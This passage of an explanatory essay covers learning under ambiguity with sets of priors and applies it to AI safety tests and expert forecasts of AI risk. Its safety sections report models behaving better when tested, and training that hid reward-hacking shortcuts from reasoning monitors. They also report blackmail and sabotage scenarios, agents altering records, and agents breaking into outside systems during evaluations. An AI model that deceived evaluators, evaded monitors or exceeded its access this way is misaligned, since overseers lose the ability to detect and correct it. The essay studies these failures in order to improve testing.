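| White, red, repeated forever | 50%–58% after an even number of draws, 56%–62% after an odd number |
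| From an urn that is half white | Keeps returning to 50%–58% |

Ambiguity disappears when the data favor one of her models over the other, whether or not that model is true. In the last two rows, neither model gains a lasting advantage, so the priors still matter. A narrow range may therefore show only that one model fit the data better than the others.

Exact ties like these are rare if a person has a short list of models and the process never changes. But Marinacci and Massari are reluctant to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. Investors have a lot of data on stock returns and several models of them, and no test has clearly established which model is best.

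### When the observations don't bear on the question

In another of their examples, each ball is one of three colors. Two models agree that the first color has a probability of 1/2. One gives the second color 3/8 and the third 1/8, and the other reverses these. One prior gives the first model a probability of 30%, and another gives it 70%. If every ball drawn is of the first color, both models predict the data equally well, so the probability of the second color stays between 20% and 30% however many balls are drawn.

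The same thing happened with the assistant who reported only "red" or "not red", and with Lim's official, whose study could not show how her own population differed from the one studied. Statisticians call the unknown quantity in each of these cases unidentified, because different values of it give the observations the same probabilities.

Sometimes the data limit an unidentified quantity without determining it. Suppose 80% of people answer a health survey, and 10% of those who answer are ill. If nothing is known about the rest, the share of the population that is ill could be anywhere from 8% (if none of the rest are ill) to 28% (if all of them are). A larger survey makes these two limits more accurate, but only evidence about the people who didn't answer can bring them closer together.

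### When nobody knows what the data mean

In the pump example, every prior agreed about how a given failure rate would affect the test results. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, drop this assumption. They describe a series of urns, each holding five black or white balls. A single coin toss determines the color of one ball, the "coin ball", in every urn. For each urn, a new administrator who knows nothing about the earlier administrators chooses the other four balls, including at least one of each color. Someone then draws one ball from each urn.

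Before any draws, the coin ball is black with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the next draw is black with a probability of 30% to 70%. The decision maker can hope to learn the color of the coin ball, but she can learn nothing from past draws about what the next administrator will do.

Even the coin ball's color is hard to learn. Suppose 60% of the draws are black. If three of the other four balls in every urn were black, a black coin ball would make 80% of draws black and a white one 60%, so the record suggests that the coin ball is white. If only one of the other four were black, the figures would be 40% and 20%, and the same record would suggest that the coin ball is black. A decision maker who keeps every such theory and updates each by Bayes' rule becomes less certain of the coin ball's color as the evidence accumulates.

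| Draws | Black draws | Probability that the coin ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 37%–82% |
| 10 | 6 | 26%–95% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.5%–nearly 100% |

Epstein and Schneider therefore add a likelihood-ratio test. It works like Kovach's threshold, with α in place of ρ, but the decision maker applies it to theories. Each theory combines a prior for the coin ball with an assumption about the other balls in each past urn. She also repeats the test on the whole record after every draw, so a discarded theory can return. When α is 0.001, the range for the coin ball still widens between the 5th and 20th draws before it narrows. In the long run, if more than half of the draws are black, any α above 0 makes her certain that the coin ball is black.

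The next draw remains ambiguous. If the coin ball is black, the probability of drawing a black ball is between 40% and 80%, a gap as wide as the one at the start. If all the draws had come from one urn with fixed contents, the range would have shrunk to a single value, 60%.

The test can also make her certain of something false. If the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to include three black balls, 60% of the draws are black, and she concludes that the coin ball is black. The theory that best fits the data is chosen in hindsight, and assumes that each black draw came from an urn with three other black balls and each white draw from an urn with only one. The true theory fits the data less well, so she discards it.

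Measurements of unknown precision raise a similar problem. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023) discusses a model in which each reading is correct on average, but its standard deviation could be anything between two limits. Under full Bayesian updating, ambiguity about the true value never disappears. Suppose the limits are 1 and 2, and half the readings are positive and average 1, while the other half are negative and average −1. Bayes' rule gives a reading with a standard deviation of 1 four times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate therefore ends near 0.6 under a prior that assigns a standard deviation of 1 to the positive readings and 2 to the negative ones, and near −0.6 under the opposite prior. The paper's own method uses the average of all the readings and removes the ambiguity. That is a good reason to prefer it here, though ambiguity can remain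 under this method too if the readings may also be biased.

If the quality of the data is unknown but constant, ambiguity about it may slow learning without preventing it. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a person who chooses a rule for forming beliefs that minimizes her largest expected regret, measured against someone who knows how accurate the signals are. If the signals have some fixed accuracy above chance, she eventually learns the truth. After n signals, her error falls roughly as e^(−C√n), for some constant C, whereas the error of the person who knows the accuracy falls exponentially in n. But she can't know in advance how many signals she will need, because for any number of signals there is an accuracy so close to chance that substantial regret remains.

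### Ambiguity that comes from the rule

In some models, ambiguity persists even when a person observes a single unchanging urn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (Zimper and Ma, 2016) tries to explain an experiment in which people continued to violate one of the axioms of expected utility after they had a chance to learn. In the model, a person keeps a prior if its expected log-likelihood is at least γ times the highest in the set, where γ is a "stubbornness" parameter unrelated to Bradley's γ. Log-likelihoods are negative, so raising γ above 1 lets the person keep more priors.

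Suppose each prior assigns probability 1 to one composition of an urn, and half of the balls drawn are black. The table compares this rule with Epstein and Schneider's test.

| Draws | Likelihood-ratio test, α = 0.1 | Zimper and Ma's rule, γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39%–61% | 32%–68% |
| 10,000 | 49%–51% | 32%–68% |

The likelihood-ratio test becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, because small differences in fit multiply with every draw. Zimper and Ma's rule in effect compares the average fit per draw, so its range stays the same. After 10,000 draws, it still keeps a composition that makes the data about 10^300 times less probable than the best-fitting one does. The rule may describe how stubborn people update, but it doesn't justify remaining so uncertain.

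### Inertia

A set of priors can also be too wide to learn. Return to the pump, but suppose that the engineer has no evidence at all and admits every γ between 0 and 1 and every positive λ. For any number of starts n and failures s, the probability of failure approaches γ as λ grows:

(γλ + s) / (λ + n) → γ.

She can choose γ as close to 0 or 1 as she likes and then make λ large enough to outweigh the data, so the range runs from 0 to 1 however many tests she does. For example, if the pump fails 1,000 times in a row, the prior with γ = 1% and λ = 1,000,000 still gives the next failure a probability of 1.1%.

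This problem is called inertia, and Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it threatens nearly all the beliefs of anyone who adopts sets of priors in order to respect the evidence. If their set must include every prior the evidence allows, it must include almost every prior before they have any evidence. James Joyce, who adopts sets of priors for this reason, accepts inertia in some cases, but Vallinder thinks the problem is so widespread that we should reject the view.

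The simplest solution is to limit λ. Walley proposed a model that fixes λ and allows any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the engineer's range runs from s / (λ + n) to (s + λ) / (λ + n). She starts with a range from 0 to 1 and can still learn. However, someone has to choose λ without evidence. After 20 starts with no failures, the upper probability is 9% if λ is 2 and 50% if λ is 20, so with a threshold of 15%, whether she approves the pump depends on the choice of λ. Bradley says the speed of learning is arguably a matter of taste. Vallinder replies that if the initial set is largely subjective, a set of priors loses much of its advantage over a single subjective prior.

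Walley's solution also requires accurate observations. Suppose λ is 2 and a gauge reports that the pump failed on ten starts in a row. If the gauge is never wrong, the lower probability of another failure is 10/12, or 83%. If the gauge is wrong 10% of the time, the lower probability is 0. Ten such errors in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, but the set includes priors on which the pump is so unlikely to ever fail that gauge errors are still the more probable explanation. Alberto Piatti and co-authors have studied this limit on learning from imperfect observations.

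Other remedies also have drawbacks. Discarding priors that predicted badly lets a person who starts in complete ignorance learn, but it can lead to sure loss. Hibshman and Weninger add sets of beliefs about sets of beliefs, and conjecture from simulations that the highest level converges to a uniform distribution over the original set. They recommend that distribution as a natural prior for statistical tests, which nearly replaces the set with a single prior. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) proposes constraints on the set as a whole. Such a constraint could require that the set allow learning, but many sets would satisfy it, and someone would still have to choose one.

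### Judging whether evidence can narrow a range

These questions can help someone decide whether a body of evidence is able to narrow a range, preferably before anyone pays to collect it:

1. Would the data have had a different probability if the quantity had a different value? If not, a larger sample won't help, and the money should go to a different kind of observation.
2. Has anyone measured how often the instrument or informant is wrong? If the error rate is ambiguous, work out the range again at both of its limits.
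3. Will the process that produced the data still be operating when the decision takes effect? If it may change, how much could it change between one observation and the next?
4. How much evidence would it take to move the most extreme prior in the set? If no amount would be enough, the set shows inertia, and whoever narrows it should explain why.
5. Does the range still narrow if every prior stays in the set? If it narrows only after some are discarded, the result depends on the rule for discarding them.
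6. Does the best model fit the data well, or only better than the others?
7. If everything goes as hoped, will the upper probability fall below the precaution threshold?

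## Safety tests of uncertain reliability

A pass on a safety test is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous AI system would have failed it. Developers often have little evidence about a test's miss rate, the probability that a dangerous system passes. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. In the earlier release examples, a test had the same miss rate, such as 30%, under every prior. If the miss rate differs between priors, the test can dilate the probability of danger.

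### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe any real system. A developer thinks a new AI system has a 5% to 20% probability of being dangerous. A safe system passes the test 95% of the time. The miss rate could be anything from 10% to 100%, and the set of priors includes every combination of a probability of danger p and a miss rate m within these limits. Bayes' rule gives

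P(dangerous | pass) = pm / (pm + 0.95(1 − p))

P(dangerous | failure) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 0.05(1 − p)).

After a pass, the probability of danger is lowest when p is 5% and m is 10%, at 0.005 / 0.9075, or 0.006. It is highest when p is 20% and m is 100%, at 0.20 / 0.96, or 0.208. After a failure, the probability is 0 if m is 100%, and it reaches 0.18 / 0.22, or 0.818, if p is 20% and m is 10%. The range widens from 5%–20% to 0.6%–20.8% after a pass and to 0%–81.8% after a failure. Both new ranges contain the old one, so the test dilates the probability of danger.

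This happens only because the set includes miss rates above 95%. At such a rate, dangerous systems pass more often than safe ones, so a pass is weak evidence of danger and a failure is evidence of safety. This could occur if a dangerous system behaves especially well when it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

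| Possible miss rates | Danger after a pass | Danger after a failure | Danger after a pass, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%–100% | 0.6%–20.8% | 0%–81.8% | 20.8% |
| 10%–95% | 0.6%–20.0% | 5.0%–81.8% | 5%–20% |
| 10%–90% | 0.6%–19.1% | 9.5%–81.8% | 4.7% |
| 10%–67% | 0.6%–15.0% | 25.8%–81.8% | 3.6% |
| 10%–50% | 0.6%–11.6% | 34.5%–81.8% | 2.7% |

Ruling out miss rates above 95% ends the dilation but doesn't help the developer much. If the precaution threshold is 15%, a maxmin decision maker who updates every prior still holds back after a pass, because the upper probability is 20%. She would also have held back without the test, so she has no reason to wait for it.

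Maximum likelihood updating does worse. If the miss rate could be as high as 100%, it gives a probability of 20.8% after a pass and 81.8% after a failure. Both are above the original range, which is a sure loss. If the miss rate could be no higher than 90%, the probability after a pass drops to 4.7%, and the developer releases the system. The rule switches from the most pessimistic estimate of danger to the most optimistic, although the developer has learned only that the test catches at least 10% of dangerous systems.

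For someone who updates every prior, a pass justifies release only if the miss rate is low enough. Let u be the upper probability of danger before the test, T the precaution threshold and s the probability that a safe system passes. The upper probability after a pass is at or below T when the highest possible miss rate is no more than

s × T / (1 − T) × (1 − u) / u.

Here that is 0.95 × (0.15 / 0.85) × (0.80 / 0.20), or about 67%. The test can be quite poor, provided the developer knows how poor it is. The requirement is stricter if the system might be more dangerous to begin with. The miss rate must be below about 39% if u is 30%, and below about 17% if u is 50%.

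Repeating the test helps only under certain conditions. If the miss rate is at most 90% and each run has an independent chance of catching a dangerous system, seven passes bring the upper probability below 15%. But if a dangerous system that passes one run would pass them all, seven passes provide no more evidence than one. And if the miss rate could be 100%, more passes raise the upper probability, to 29% after ten in a row, because a safe system would eventually trigger a false alarm while a dangerous one might always pass.

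### How training changes what a test can show

According to the same roadmap, better evaluations would reduce uncertainty for policymakers. In the example, an evaluation does this when it sets a limit on the miss rate. Several findings from 2026 show how hard it is to keep such a limit valid over time.

Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable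 run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to 459. Someone who counted only the suspicious terms would have seen a 61% improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

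The share of shortcuts left unmentioned is like a miss rate for a monitor that relies on the model's own account. It counts shortcuts rather than whole systems, so it can't be used directly in the example above. Google could estimate it because the solutions contained signs of shortcuts. The result gives some support to the view that researchers can measure miss rates, but it also shows that a rate measured early in training may be only a third of the rate later on.

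*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with training a model on cases resembling a test. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered this rate to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of them.

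Separate audits of the model's behavior did not show the same improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose a developer tests each model in ten such situations and fails any model that misbehaves at least once. A model that misbehaves 22% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing, and one that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 90% chance. If the second model is just as dangerous in other situations, training has raised the test's miss rate from 8% to 90%.

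The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This also cut misbehavior on the test to about 1%, with less than a twentieth as much training text, and the model did better on a separate audit. The test remained more informative because these conversations were very unlike it. A developer who wants a pass to be informative therefore has a reason to keep some tests, and cases resembling them, out of training.

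Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer behavioral audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that fixes can generalize for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but weaker evidence about the miss rate for failures that no benchmark covers.

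### A second kind of test

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, aims partly to develop tests that could catch problems a model's behavior doesn't show. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from explaining models completely to work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from complete explanations.

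An unreliable test can still be useful alongside another test. In the constructed example, suppose that the behavioral test misses up to 90% of dangerous systems, an internal test misses up to 70%, and each clears 95% of safe systems. Passing only one of the tests leaves the upper probability of danger above the threshold. But if the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous system passes both at most 63% of the time and a safe one about 90% of the time. Passing both lowers the upper probability of danger to 14.9%, just below the threshold.

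If the internal test misses only systems that the behavioral test also misses, a dangerous system can pass both 70% of the time. The upper probability is then 16.2%, and the developer holds back. Someone therefore has to check whether the tests miss the same systems, in addition to measuring each test's miss rate.

### Measuring the miss rate

The optimistic view is that researchers can measure how reliable a safety test is by training a system to have a particular hidden flaw and seeing whether the test finds it. Because they planted the flaw, they can clearly tell whether the test succeeded. In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what the flaws are or which systems have them. If some of the systems have no flaw, the audit also measures how often the test raises a false alarm.

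The developer doesn't need many trials. In the constructed example, it needs evidence that the miss rate is below 67%. A test with a 67% miss rate would catch three planted flaws out of three only 3.6% of the time, so three successes are already strong evidence that the miss rate is lower. With 20 planted flaws, similarly strong evidence would require catching at least 11, which would happen about 3.5% of the time at a 67% miss rate.

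This calculation uses ordinary statistical confidence. Under full Bayesian updating, it works only if the developer's set contains no prior that assigns probability 1 to a high miss rate.

A bigger problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Suppose the test misses 30% of planted flaws. The developer can then release the system after a pass if natural flaws are up to 2.2 times as likely to be missed, but not if they are three times as likely. Tests on planted flaws alone can't determine how much more likely natural flaws are to be missed, but researchers could get some idea by planting flaws in several ways and seeing how much the miss rate varies.

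Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence of this kind to argue that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is widespread but unknown to the company. It draws on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, a review of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment. The report treats some of these sources as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the sources can support a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

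Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence would look reassuring half the time even if the misalignment existed. If their errors were independent, all four would look reassuring about 6% of the time. If they all depended on one mistaken assumption, the figure could be as high as 50%. The report acknowledges some possible shared weaknesses, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

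Comparing two separate searches for flaws can also show what each one misses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company built an automated system to look for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and compared it with programs that paid outsiders to find such weaknesses between April and September 2026. As an invented example, suppose one search finds 30 weaknesses, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first search found 12 of the second's 20, so its miss rate is about 40%. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives an estimate of about 50 weaknesses in all, 12 of them on neither list. The true number is probably higher if some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find.

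Some cases come from real incidents. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitor OpenAI now uses was not running at the time, but Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a monitor with a 67% miss rate would still catch one case in three. The evidence is weaker if the developers adjusted the monitor after studying the incident. Companies can collect more cases as incidents occur, but their records will leave out any incident that nobody noticed, so an estimate from known incidents alone will tend to understate the miss rate.

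Other incidents suggest that audits had found the right problems. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported, partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both traits in earlier reports on its models, but finding them didn't prevent the incidents, because a low miss rate reduces risk only if someone acts on what the test finds.

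### Evidence that expires

A measured miss rate applies to the systems that researchers tested, which are soon out of date. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads a newer model's reasoning is therefore likely to have a higher miss rate than the one measured on an older model.

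In the constructed example, suppose the developer has shown that the miss rate is at most 50% for the current system. A pass then gives an upper probability of 11.6%, and she releases the system. She thinks the miss rate for the next system could be as high as 75%. A pass would then give an upper probability of 16.5%, so she would not release that system until she had measured the miss rate again.

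Her range widened because the system changed, not because she observed something new, so this isn't dilation. Testing the new system can narrow her range again, but repeating a test that causes dilation doesn't help unless someone also learns about its miss rate.

A large trial of AI help in biology shows how specific good evidence can be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

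| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Neither difference in success was statistically significant. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

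This rules out very large effects but not the 2.25-fold effect that experts and skilled forecasters had expected (27% against 12%). The trial was more informative about the overall level of success. Even 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% is about 17%, well below the forecast of 27%. For someone worried about what novices could do with those models, the top of the range probably fell.

The trial did not settle the question for later models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems or for systems with additional tools. They also expect people to get better at using AI for help. Suppose, for illustration, that later progress could have multiplied the effect by anything from 1 to 3. The range for a typical task would then run from 0.74 to about 7.9. To decide about a model released now, a maxmin decision maker would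 need a new trial or a defensible limit on how much has changed since 2025.

The type of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. But a safety case that relied on either study alone would misrepresent the risk from the other kind of task.

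### Harms that nobody had listed

Research can also raise an estimate of risk by finding a harm that nobody had considered. *Dark Speculation* divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism, in one case estimating their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

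Suppose an analyst adds up the probabilities of the harms on her list and gets a 1% to 4% chance of catastrophe. A new scenario then adds another route to catastrophe, which the underwriters give a probability of 0% to 3%. If the new route and the old harms can't happen together, her range becomes 1% to 7%. The probabilities that her original set of priors gave the old harms haven't changed. Bayes' rule could not have produced the new range, because the original set gave no probability to the new route.

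This also differs from dilation because the range does not have to widen. The search may find no harms, or only implausible ones. *Dark Speculation* predicts that its process will reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a detailed scenario gives underwriters specific steps to judge.

If the analyst expects the next search to raise her upper probability whatever it finds, she should raise it now, perhaps by setting aside some probability for unlisted harms. With an allowance of 0% to 5%, her original range would have been 1% to 9%. The new scenario might then use up to 3 points of the allowance, leaving the total unchanged. But nobody has a reliable way to choose the size of the allowance, and a large one could keep her above her precaution threshold no matter how well the system did on tests for known harms.

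Anthropic's research on misbehaving agents is a small example of such a discovery. After the company had made substantial progress on its original blackmail test, its follow-up explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and described four more kinds of failure, including agents altering records and mislabeling a transcript. Someone whose estimate covered only blackmail and the other original cases would have had to raise it. But the researchers also point out that once developers have a concrete example of a failure, they can measure it and build safeguards against it. They can then plant the same flaw in other systems to find out how often their tests miss it.

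## Whether expert estimates of AI risk have converged

If research were settling how dangerous AI is, the people who follow it should increasingly agree. Since 2022, forecasting researchers have been asking experts for the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe.

A spread of expert estimates differs from one person's set of priors. Each estimate is what an expert believes after considering the evidence she has, so two experts may differ only because they have different evidence. The spread also depends on which experts the researchers invite. It can be too narrow if the experts share a mistake, or too wide if some know little about the subject. A decision maker may therefore have good reason to leave some experts' probabilities out of her set, or to include probabilities that none of them holds.

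The spread of expert estimates can show whether shared evidence brings informed people's views closer together. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors can't disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and people who start from different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. They may expect their opinions to merge eventually, but the theorems about merging don't specify how long it will take.

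### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They forecast several threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others.

| Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
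|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 check of some of the shorter-term forecasts, which showed that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. They had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

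Someone who discards priors that predicted badly might now drop the superforecasters' view, although the experts also predicted slower progress than occurred. She would be judging opinions about extinction by how well their holders predicted AI test scores.

### Skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, as does a paper published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of them. Because the researchers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show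 how common either view is.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held regular one-on-one calls in which each summarized the other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

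The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still 167 times as high at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, not to the skeptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments well. Adversarial collaborations also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, in which about 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

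### Measuring what would change people's minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 questions whose answers might change people's estimates. Nearly all would be settled by 2030. For the most promising questions, each participant gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe after a "yes". The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe after a "no", because the average of the two catastrophe probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the participant's original estimate.

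They scored each question by its value of information, which is the amount a person expects the answer to change her estimate:

Σ P(answer) × D(answer),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her estimate after that answer and her estimate now. They compared this with the score of a perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose someone's estimate is 20%, and she sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If her estimate would be 28% after a "yes" and 15.7% after a "no", the question scores about 2% of the maximum.

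A separate measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect an answer to narrow the gap between their estimates. The table gives each group's median estimate after each answer, and the expected change in the gap for the median pair, where each pair is one skeptic and one concerned participant.

| Question | Concerned, after yes / no | Skeptics, after yes / no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
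| Will evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 5.4% narrower |
| Will major powers be at war for a year or more? | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.1% narrower |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 0.6% narrower |
| Will the world economy grow over 15% in a year by 2070? | 26% / 19.8% | 0.50% / 0.10% | 5.3% wider |
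| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 10.3% wider |

Among questions that will be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's top question was about alignment researchers, at 2.4% of the maximum, and the skeptics' was about superforecasters, at 1.2%. The median skeptic saw no value in learning whether the alignment researchers had become less worried.

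The question about self-replication narrows the gap most, and Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, starts at 0.2% and would hardly move after either answer. Yael starts at 22.9% and would go to 30.5% after a "yes" or 19.4% after a "no". The gap is 22.7 points now and would become about 30.3 or 19.2. Blake gives "yes" a probability of 15% and Yael gives it 31.5%. With a compromise of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The researchers' logarithmic measure puts the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points.)

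The result depends heavily on the compromise between Yael's and Blake's probabilities. If we use Yael's probability, the expected gap doesn't shrink, because someone with a single prior can't expect evidence to lower her own estimate. If we use Blake's, it shrinks by 1.8 points, because Blake thinks a "no" is likely, which would lower Yael's estimate. The small convergence the researchers calculated therefore mostly reflects the skeptic's expectation that the concerned participant will turn out to have been too worried.

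### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger and longer project that the institute began in 2025, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Roughly half of the total variance in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts all agreed on a central forecast but stayed as unsure as they are now, the total standard deviation would fall by only about 29%.

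In spring 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time, asking how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

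The two groups also nearly agree about when AI will outperform skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work. Both give it an 80% chance of happening by 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did.

These questions are about speed and impact, however, and a person can expect enormous impact without expecting disaster. In the next survey, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

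| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert with these forecasts would learn a lot from seeing how fast AI progresses. If she thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between, her estimate for 2100 would be 6% now and either 2% or 10% in 2030. Learning which scenario was right would score about 7% of the maximum on the 2023 measure, well above the median score in either group for any question due by 2030.

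The survey doesn't show whether estimates of catastrophe have converged, because the institute published no earlier round of the same question and medians don't measure spread. The survey also closed on June 10, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

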